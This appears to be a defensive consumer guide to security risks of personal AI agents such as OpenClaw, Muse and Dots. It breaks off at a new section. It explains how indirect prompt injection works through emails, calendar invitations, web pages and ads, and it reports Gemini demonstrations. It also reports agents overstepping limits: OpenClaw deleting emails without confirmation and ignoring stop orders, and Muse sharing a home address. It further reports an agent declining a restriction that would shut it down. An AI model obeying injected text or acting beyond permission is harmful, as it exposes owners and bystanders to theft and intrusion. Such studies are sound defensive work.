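# Security Risks of Personal AI Agents for Consumers, and How They Are Assessed

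## What personal AI agents are and how security risk is assessed

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person through that person's own accounts and devices, often while the person is busy with something else. It can read its owner's email, fill in a form on a website, book a trip or pay for groceries. These agents came into wide public use in 2026. The best known are OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines, and Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which are services that run on the companies' servers. The access an owner gives an agent limits both how useful it can be and how much harm it can cause if something goes wrong. A security assessment estimates how large that harm could be and how likely it is, so that the owner can decide whether to accept the risk.

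### How an agent carries out a request

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. An agent wraps the model in an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model the owner's request and a list of tools (search the calendar, send an email, open a web page). The model writes which tool to use and with what inputs, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and picks the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the owner instead of another tool request. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern and an alternative that OpenClaw also supports, in which the model drafts a whole plan first and then works through it.

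The loop also uses connectors, credentials, skills and memory. A connector lets the agent read from an outside service such as email or a calendar, act there, or both. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to the service that the agent may act for its owner. A skill is an add-on package that gives the agent a new ability. According to Wang and colleagues, an OpenClaw skill contains a description that helps the agent find it, instructions in plain language, and supporting files that can include runnable scripts. Memory is the notes an agent keeps between sessions, such as its owner's preferences.

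Scheduled tasks and events can start the loop without a new request, so an agent may be reading and acting while the user is away. OpenClaw has a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to check its task list. ChatGPT can also react to events. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a conversation that receives new messages from a Slack channel the user has asked it to monitor.

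Suppose the owner types "move my dentist appointment to next week" into a chat window. The program combines this message with the agent's standing instructions, some notes from memory and the list of tools, and sends it all to the model. The model first outputs a request to search the calendar for "dentist". The program runs the search with the calendar credential and finds an entry for Thursday at ten. The entry has no contact details, so the model requests an email search, which finds the clinic's confirmation and a link for changing the appointment. The agent opens the link in a browser and logs in to the clinic's site with a login the owner has saved. The clinic has three free slots next week, and the agent checks the calendar again and rules out two of them.

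At this point, a cautiously designed agent shows an approval prompt, which is a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. The user approves moving the appointment to Tuesday at nine. The agent then submits the form, reads the resulting page to check that the change went through, and moves the calendar entry. It may also save a note that the user likes mornings, and schedule a check the next day for the clinic's new confirmation.

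The owner's seven-word request didn't mention a calendar, mailbox, browser or password, so the model selected all of those itself. It also read two texts that came from someone other than the owner, the email and the clinic's web page. Reading outside text makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone writes text so that an agent reading it follows it as an instruction.

### OpenClaw, Muse, Dots and the browser agents

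OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, meaning that the user installs and runs it on their own computer or a rented server. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It went viral in January 2026 and took its present name on 30 January. The code is open source, so anyone may read and change it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that users write to the agent from WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and similar apps, which all connect to one central process. Users choose which company's model the agent uses, or run a model on their own hardware. The agent can work directly with the files, command line and browser of the machine it runs on. Wang and colleagues reported that it had more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and by May 2026 it had about 373,000. A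 star is a bookmark, and many people star software they never install, so the count measures attention better than use.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse is a hosted agent, which means it runs on the maker's servers. Each user gets a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. They choose which services it connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. It can also shop, paying through Link, Stripe's payment service. Most uses are free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month.

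Muse spread fast, although more people have set up accounts than use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that more than 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That would be roughly 2.5 million people. Zuckerberg also named email and calendar links among the popular uses, and said that more than a quarter of the engaged users who shopped through Muse spent over $200 on an average purchase.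 These last details matter more to a security assessment than the number of users, because they show that people are already giving Muse access to their email and spending money through it.

Three weeks later, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched Dots, which are hosted agents for tasks such as "scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can also work on its owner's laptop. A hosted agent can therefore still have access to a home computer. When idle, a Dot looks for ways to help, using read-only access to its owner's apps. According to Riley, when one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the agent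 noticed, drew up the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

Individual subscribers at first needed a plan starting at $100 a month to use OpenAI's Dots. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that Dots are on by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan. With permission, a Dot can fill in logins from the password manager 1Password, but the user still approves each purchase, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which would help with scheduling but would also give strangers another way to send them text.

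An agent can keep the same name and permissions while the model inside it changes. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began sending some Dots tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with. A Dot tested for security in September may therefore differ somewhat from the one subscribers got in December.

Some web browsers also have agents built in. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) noted that the AI search company Perplexity already had a browser called Comet, and that Google and Microsoft had existing browsers that could take on AI features. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day, and ChatGPT now does the same kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can read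 the screen, click and type in the apps and sites that the user allows, and fill out forms on sites where the user is already signed in. A signed-in session gives the agent access as a credential would, but the owner never set up a connector for it, so a list of connectors will leave it out.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot or an ordinary app

A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if a person relies on it, but an agent can cause harm directly by mistakenly sending an email or deleting a file. Axios recounts one case with no attacker, in which Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then posted an account of it deleting files from her Mac.

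Agents differ from other software that can act, such as a banking app that moves money, in who decides how permissions are used and when. The bank's programmers decided in advance which button triggers a transfer, and the button does the same thing every day. An agent chooses which permissions to use as it runs, based on text it has just read. If the clinic's email had contained no link, the same dentist request might have led the agent to email the receptionist instead of using the browser. An app's permission list therefore gives a fair idea of what the app will do, while an agent's shows only the limits of what it could do. Seeing an agent handle a request well once is weak evidence that it will do so again.

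### The vocabulary of risk

An *asset* is anything the owner would mind losing or exposing. Besides money, the dentist request involved a mail archive, a login and some health information, and a mailbox also holds other people's secrets. A *threat* is a person or event that could harm an asset, with or without malice, as the deleted files show. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that allows a threat to cause harm. For a house, a burglar is a threat and an unlocked window is a vulnerability. For an agent, the threat might be a swindler who sends hostile email, and the vulnerability a model that cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

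*Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens within some stated period, and *impact* is how bad it would be. The usual formula multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × impact

As a hypothetical example, if an agent has a 2% chance each year of making a mistaken $500 purchase, the expected loss is $10 a year. Multiplying probability by loss is useful for ranking problems because it puts rare disasters and common nuisances on one scale.

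Multiplying likelihood by impact also hides how severe a loss would be. A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $1 million comes to $10 a year too, yet most households could absorb a bad $500 purchase and could not recover from losing $1 million. This is why people pay more for fire insurance than its expected payout. The formula also requires impact in a single unit, and nobody has a good way to convert a leaked medical letter into dollars. Many organisations get around this by scoring both factors from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores, but then a frequent, trivial loss and a rare catastrophe can both score 5. Nor does the product show whether the likelihood came from a thousand trials or a hunch.

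Two further problems are more serious for agents than for hazards such as house fires. The first is that an attacker can keep trying. If a hostile email fools an agent one time in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures will do better. The second problem is that a single decision by the owner can raise both likelihood and impact. Connecting a mailbox gives a thief more to take, which raises the impact, and lets strangers put text in front of the agent, which raises the likelihood. If both double, the risk goes up fourfold.

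Assessors calculate both the *risk before safeguards* and the *residual risk* that remains once safeguards are in place. For the $500 purchase, an approval prompt that catches nine mistakes in ten cuts the likelihood from 2% to 0.2%, and the expected loss from $10 a year to $1. A $100 spending limit then reduces the impact, which lowers the expected loss to 20 cents a year. That catch rate depends on the owner reading the prompts, and Meta executives told Axios that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex.

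*Risk tolerance* is the amount of residual risk that someone will accept in exchange for the benefit. No test can measure it, because it is a choice. Two people can run the same agent with the same settings, agree on every risk estimate, and still reasonably disagree about whether to keep it.

### The order of the steps

The steps of an assessment build on one another, because judging an attack requires knowing what it could reach, and judging a safeguard requires knowing which attack it should stop.

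1. List what the agent can reach, including saved logins and signed-in browser sessions, and cut whatever it does not need.
2. Find the ways in: hostile text in what the agent reads, and flaws in its software, its skills and the way its owner installed it.
3. Measure how often attacks succeed. The standard figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.
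4. Check the maker's safeguards against those attacks.
5. Work out who bears the loss if an attack succeeds anyway: the owner, the bank, the shop or the maker.
6. Compare the residual risk with the owner's risk tolerance, and then accept it, reduce the agent's access further, or do without the agent.

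## Listing and limiting what the agent can reach

The owner first lists every account, device, file store and payment method that the agent can use. For each one, the owner notes what the agent can read, change and send out. The owner then considers what a stranger could do with that access if the agent obeyed the stranger, and what the agent could do by mistake.

The agent's settings page is a good place to start, but it doesn't list signed-in browser sessions or what each account gives access to. A shop login often reaches a saved card, and a cloud drive may hold passport scans. The computer's own privacy settings also matter. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a dispute about them. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without specific permission. Meta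 replied that a user must first turn on both a Mac security setting and a Messages connector, and Aten said he had granted neither. Whoever is right, an owner who checks only the agent's settings could miss this kind of access.

Email usually belongs at the top of the list because it gives access to other accounts. Most services send password-reset links by email, so anyone who can read the mailbox can set new passwords. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and delete the originals. With the originals deleted, the owner may notice nothing. Removing the agent's permission to send email doesn't fully solve this. An agent with read-only mail access and a browser could request a reset on a shop's website, read the link when it arrives and open it. A second login check,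 such as a code from the owner's phone, makes this harder.

Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it. The list should therefore name people as well as accounts, such as a sister whose medical news is in the mail or children whose school run is in the calendar. They can't control what the agent reaches, so the owner has to consider how its access could harm them.

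### A worked example

Suppose a household connects its email, calendar, payments, smart home devices and Facebook Marketplace account to a hosted agent. This mix is realistic because Forkast lists the first four among the things Muse covered at launch, and people also use Muse to sell goods on Marketplace.

| | Read | Change | Send | Worst outcome | Possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | All messages, including reset links | Delete, archive, add filters | Mail in the owner's name | A thief takes over other accounts | Read-only access, or a separate mailbox |
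| Calendar | Where the family will be, and when | Move or delete events | Invitations | A stranger learns when the house is empty | Free and busy times only |
| Card | Past purchases | None | Payments | A thief spends up to the card's limit | A second card with a low limit |
| Marketplace account | Chats, saved pickup address | Edit listings, accept offers | Messages to buyers | A stranger gets the home address | No saved address, draft replies only |
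| Smart lock | Door status, entry log | Lock and unlock | Guest codes | A stranger enters the house | No connection, or status only |

After filling in the rows, the owner should also look for pairs of items that are much riskier together. A calendar shows when the house is empty and a lock controls the door, so an agent that can reach both could open the door while everyone is away. Removing access to either one is enough, and the lock is the obvious choice here because most people get more use out of an agent that knows their calendar.

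### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed checking whether an agent has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's text, collect the owner's data and send it to the stranger. The owner can prevent this theft by removing any one of the three.

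Of the three, the ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can fetch a web page or load an image can pass information to whoever runs the site, and so can a link that the agent offers its owner to click. An agent may therefore be able to leak its owner's email even if it can't send any. He had collected dozens of examples of such data theft, in products that included ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The makers fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But when a user combines tools from several makers, no single company can see the whole combination and block that route, and Willison advises such users to avoid having all three.

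Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his idea. It labels three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions need approval from a person or some other reliable check.

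Meta gives the example of a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never reads the instructions. Without B, it has no data worth stealing. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Both rules stop this theft, but they differ on attacks that cause damage without taking data. If a hostile web page gets an agent to delete a photo library or order a television, no private data leaves, so the trifecta doesn't cover the attack. The Rule of Two does, because deleting and buying count as changes. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in the trifecta, his own rule, and praised Meta's Rule of Two for closing it.

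Willison also objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can only change unimportant things. That answer works, but it requires the access list to count every important system under B. A smart lock holds little private data, so an owner who took B to mean only "private data" would wrongly leave it out.

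Neither rule addresses an agent's own mistakes, a limit Meta acknowledges. Filtering by "trusted senders" is also weaker than it sounds, because a friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. Because the Rule of Two applies to a single session, hostile text that the agent saves to memory in one session can be present in a later one that includes private data.

The larger problem is that useful personal agents tend to need all three properties. Moving a dentist appointment took an email from outside (A), a mailbox and a saved login (B), and a submitted form (C). An owner could split such jobs. For example, the agent could research a trip in a session with no access to personal accounts, and the owner could then type the chosen flight into a second session that can pay. This is safer, but the owner has to do some of the work the agent was supposed to take over. Meta also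 concedes that the rule fits background tasks badly, because stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. Background work is the main selling point of Muse and Dots. In practice, most owners will rely on the rule's exception, which is human approval.

### What each cut costs

An owner can remove some of an agent's access with almost no inconvenience, such as a connector that hasn't been used for a month or the right to delete. Few people need an agent that can permanently destroy things, and a full archive folder is only a minor nuisance. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a setting in its Cowork agent that lets the agent read and edit files in a folder but not delete them. An owner can also remove the saved address from a marketplace profile and type it once per sale instead.

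Limiting the agent to read-only email is more inconvenient because the owner has to send every reply, though the agent can still find a booking, summarise a long thread and notice a bill. Muse users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. A permission that ends with the task suits occasional jobs, such as selling a bicycle, because the owner doesn't have to remember to remove it.

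A spending cap limits the loss to a known amount but doesn't make losses less frequent. How much it gets in the way depends on what people buy. A $100 cap would block many ordinary orders for the Muse shoppers whose average purchase is over $200, but would hardly affect a household that uses its agent for groceries.

Users have a similar choice with a browser agent, which they can leave logged out of their accounts. In a post that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended doing this whenever a task doesn't require action in those accounts. A logged-out agent can compare prices just as well, but it can't check an order's status.

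A separate mailbox gives the most protection but also limits the agent's usefulness the most. The owner gives the agent its own address and forwards bookings and bills to it, while banks and other important services keep sending reset links to the old one. The agent then can't spot anything the owner forgot to forward. The early tester whose Dot noticed an unsent invoice would have lost that kind of help. This is a good trade for someone whose agent mostly handles travel and deliveries, but it removes much of the benefit for someone who wants an agent to catch what they've missed.

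### Harm without an attacker

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, asked Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Grantham-Philips reports, a buyer he didn't know was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given out his address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Robb later traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

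The buyer was honest, and Muse stayed within its permissions. Disclosing the address required only the ability to read it and to message buyers, and Muse had both. Muse also had all three parts of the trifecta, namely a stranger's messages, private data and a way to send it. The Rule of Two would have required approval, but "always allow" had turned approval off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies a general weakness of such settings, which is that they show the user fewer prompts but silently widen what the agent may do. Muse also made an error unrelated to permissions. It suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, and Meta acknowledged the mistake.

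Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had a different failure with OpenClaw in February 2026. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it gained her trust there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then let it loose on her real inbox with the instruction "confirm before acting", and it deleted hundreds of messages without asking. She ordered it to stop in chat messages, Krebs on Security (2026) reports, but could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. (Axios described the loss as files from her Mac, but Yue's own posts are about email.)

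Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that her real inbox was much larger than the test one. The text grew too long for the model, she said, so OpenClaw condensed it and her instruction was lost. Weeks of good behaviour on the small inbox were therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle the real one. Unlike a permission, "confirm before acting" was only text for the model to read, so it could be dropped. If the email connection had lacked permission to delete, the messages would have survived even without the instruction.

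### What approval prompts catch

An approval prompt works best when the request looks wrong, as with a payment to an unknown shop or a home address in a message to a stranger. It works less well when the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

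They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
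| The same facts, with the action's overall effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, although the small difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long to answer as with the ordinary one. Real owners may do worse, since they see far fewer unsafe requests and have less reason to stay alert.

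The earlier example of the mistaken $500 purchase assumed that an owner who is prompted catches nine mistakes in ten. If the owner misses 55% of them, as the volunteers did with the ordinary prompt, the expected loss only falls from $10 a year to $5.50.

Consumers also approve actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. They probably wanted some of these, such as an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% accepted and many travellers would welcome. But 35% also let the agent read private messages it didn't need.

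Another group in the study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan can't establish why they approved so many, though having written rules may have made them feel safer. The few "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention. "Never" is therefore a better choice than "ask" for actions an owner is sure they don't want, such as issuing a door code.

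Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to measure *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. The evidence on longer use comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. That could be because most requests deserved approval, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt the more they saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of the 290, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because every report involved harm, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

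*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval is weak evidence that a user trusts the agent, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Makers could misread it and offer "always allow" to someone who has stopped reading the prompts. Michael and Roesner reviewed five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that the only way to avoid constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer over which users had little or no control.

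It makes sense for the household in the table to use prompts sparingly. The agent can read the calendar without one. It should prompt the owner before each purchase and each message to a new person, and the owner should actually read those prompts. Deleting mail and opening the door shouldn't depend on a prompt at all, because the owner can remove the agent's rights to do either.

### A guide for people without technical training

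People who run OpenClaw themselves have more to set up and nobody to do it for them. In June 2026 Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, published a guide to seven risks:

- excessive privileges and unsafe default settings
- malicious skills and other add-on software
- prompt injection
- the agent's own mistakes
- leaked credentials
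- runaway charges for using the model
- flaws that arrive with rapid updates.

The guide gives plain advice for each risk. For example, it recommends that owners run the agent under a user account without administrator rights, back up files before letting the agent reorganise them, and pay for the model with prepaid credit so that a runaway task stops when the money runs out. It also recommends using the sandbox, which is optional in OpenClaw according to Sophos and imperfect according to the program's own documentation.

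Zheng and colleagues also built a skill, Aegis4All, to help users follow the advice. It checks the installation and gives a score out of 100, adds safety rules to the agent's standing instructions, and offers repair guides. On two test machines, the scores rose from 58 to 76 and from 62.5 to 76.5. Ten volunteers with no computing background then tried it. All completed the scan and at least one repair, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six of the seven who said they basically understood the guides finished all the repairs, but none of the three who found the guides confusing did.

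The study is decent evidence that beginners who understand the instructions can follow the procedure, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes them safer. The skill awards points for making the changes it recommends, so the score would rise even if those changes stopped no attacks, and the researchers ran no attacks to check. They also had no comparison group using an ordinary checklist. On both machines, the agent declined to move itself to a limited user account, one of the most valuable changes, because the move would have shut it down midway. The added safety rules are only text for the model to follow. OpenClaw reloads them at the start of each session, which makes them more durable than Yue's chat message, but they don't remove any of the agent's permissions.

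### Stopping an agent and recovering

An owner should know how to stop the agent before they need to. Yue's experience suggests that messaging it to stop is unreliable. The dependable way to stop a self-hosted agent is to end the program or switch off the machine, and an owner who travels needs a way to do that remotely. The owner of a hosted agent can pause it in the maker's app and disconnect it from the most sensitive accounts.

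Next, the owner should remove each connector from the agent's settings, revoke its access on the service's own security page, and sign out all other sessions. Removing the connector alone may not cancel a key that someone has already copied. Email should come first, because anyone who can read it can use reset links to undo the other password changes. The owner should do all this from a device that the agent can't reach, and freeze any payment card the agent had access to. Reporting bad charges quickly helps with any later refund claim.

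The owner can then check what the agent did. Sent mail shows who received what, and the trash folder may still hold deleted messages. Mail filters and forwarding rules also need checking, since a hidden rule can keep leaking messages after the agent is gone. In the example household, the owner would also look through orders, marketplace chats, calendar invitations and door codes, and warn anyone whose information leaked.

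Last, before switching the agent back on, the owner should clear its memory. Anthropic warns that hostile text in stored notes, or in the files of a scheduled task, loads again every time the agent starts. The owner should delete any note or task they don't recognise. If in doubt, they should erase the whole memory, though they will then have to teach the agent their preferences again.

Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing access later doesn't take back what it has seen. Turning off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT, for example, doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. OpenAI lets users request deletion, though their rights depend on where they live.

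## Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

A stranger can sometimes misuse someone's agent just by getting it to read text the stranger wrote. This doesn't require stealing a password or breaking into anything, because the agent already has the owner's credentials. An owner who has finished the access list should therefore go through it again and ask who else can put text in each place on it.

### How prompt injection works

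Suppose a scammer sends the owner an email that looks like a reminder from a dental practice, the day before the owner asks the agent to move the dentist appointment. Further down, the email contains instructions for an AI system to forward the owner's recent bank messages to an outside address.

1. The swindler's work ends with sending the email. It now sits in the mailbox with the clinic's real confirmation.
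2. The owner asks the agent to move the appointment. The agent searches for "dentist" and finds both emails, and the program adds them to the text that already holds the standing instructions and the owner's request.
3. The model receives all this as one long run of text and works out what should come next. The program may put labels around the emails, but the labels are just more text. Usually a good model carries on with the appointment. Occasionally it treats the swindler's paragraph as part of its task and outputs a request to find and forward the bank messages.
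4. The program runs that request with the owner's mail credential. The mail service has no reason to refuse, since the credential is genuine.

The agent may then move the appointment as usual, which leaves the owner with no reason to suspect anything.

This is *indirect* injection, in which the attacker leaves text where a model will read it while working for someone else. In *direct* injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) distinguishes the two by the user's role, which is attacker in a direct attack and victim in an indirect one. Owners of personal agents mostly face the indirect kind, but the distinction is less clear for OpenClaw because it takes requests through chat apps. The possible attackers listed in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang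 and colleagues, 2026) include strangers who message the agent and members of a public channel it reads.

Attackers often hide their instructions from people, for example by matching the text's colour to the background. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with 24 injection attempts. Unit 42 also found instructions in plain view in page footers, which few visitors read.

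### Where hostile text gets in

Ordinary phishing usually fails if the victim doesn't click. Most routes to an agent have no such step.

| Entry point | How the text gets there | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address can send it | No click. The owner asks about mail, or the agent checks it on its own |
| Calendar invitation | Many calendars add invitations on arrival | No click and no need to accept. The owner asks about coming events |
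| Web page | The attacker builds a page, posts a comment or places an advertisement | No click. The agent opens the page during a search |
| Shared document | The attacker shares a file or attaches it to an email | Usually has to ask the agent to read it |
| Link | The attacker adds text to the end of a genuine site's address | Has to open the link or pass it to the agent, unless the agent follows links by itself |
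| Image | The text is in the picture or its written description | No click, if the agent reads the page or message around it |
| Message from a person or another agent | The sender writes to a chat or mailbox that the agent monitors | No click |

In the email and calendar attacks that Nassi and colleagues call "1/2-click", the victim has to ask the assistant about messages or meetings, which people do several times a day. An agent that starts work on a timer or an incoming message doesn't need that request, so its owner has one less chance to stop an attack. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may need no input from the user at all.

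Google Calendar has a setting that adds invitations automatically only when the owner knows the sender. The setting is worth turning on, but Nassi and colleagues point out two limits. Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the owner's contacts, which may discourage people from using it. It also still adds invitations from known senders, such as a jealous spouse or former friend, who may be more interested than a stranger in learning where the owner is.

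Keeping the agent to reputable websites is weaker protection than it seems, because a page can contain text that its publisher didn't write, such as comments. *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, describes criminals preparing to put instructions in advertisements as well. One example hid them in an image's written description, which most visitors never see. Unit 42 describes a similar technique for links, which adds instructions after the "#" in a legitimate site's address, so checking the site's name doesn't help.

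Messages from other agents will become a bigger risk as more people use agents. Nassi and colleagues cite earlier research on an AI "worm", a hostile prompt that spreads from one AI application to the next. A friend's agent could write a message containing such a prompt and send it from the friend's real account.

### Demonstrations on Gemini and AI browsers

In 2025, Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In several of them, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about the week's events and then thanked the assistant, it deleted a calendar event, turned on a boiler or opened a window. Gemini could also open other apps on Android phones, and the researchers used this to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

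Google had a safeguard against this kind of spread. Gemini used a coordinating model with a separate helper for each service, and no helper could start another, so the calendar helper couldn't open a window. The safeguard failed because the calendar helper passed the invitation's title to the coordinator as part of an ordinary answer, and the coordinator could start the home helper. The title contained hostile instructions, including one to wait until the user typed an everyday word such as "thanks".

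Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their likelihood score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks needed:

- an ordinary laptop (3)
- a computing graduate's skills (2)
- no particular timing (3)
- the victim's email address (2)
- less than a day's preparation (3)
- a routine action by the user (2).

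The average is 2.5, labeled "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is, not how often it happens. An easy attack can still be rare if few people have a reason to try it.

The researchers ran the experiments only on their own accounts and reported their findings to Google in February 2025. By the time they published, Google had added more confirmation requests, stricter handling of web addresses and software that looks for injected text. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

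In a 2026 demonstration, researchers got agents in AI browsers to play fake games that the agents could win only by breaking their own safety rules (Harper, 2026, *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*). The Gemini attack had used similar persuasion. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies one of the calendar invitations as social engineering (manipulation by deceit) because it gave the model a new role in which the harmful action seemed to be its job. Unit 42 found that most injections on live websites also rely on deceit, making false claims of authority or presenting requests as security updates or tests.

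The security company Zscaler tested an agent against a scam page it had found online. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the page as documentation for a fake software package, with hidden text claiming that a $3 licence would fix an error. Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models. Four of the models made the payment. The test agent was not a consumer product, and an approval prompt or a list of permitted shops might have stopped the payments.

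In another test, Zscaler showed 26 models a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None accepted the fake when they also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other search results, and a different model accepted it when shown only the fake page. An owner can apply this by giving the agent a bank's or shop's exact address instead of asking it to find the site.

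### Planted notes that act days later

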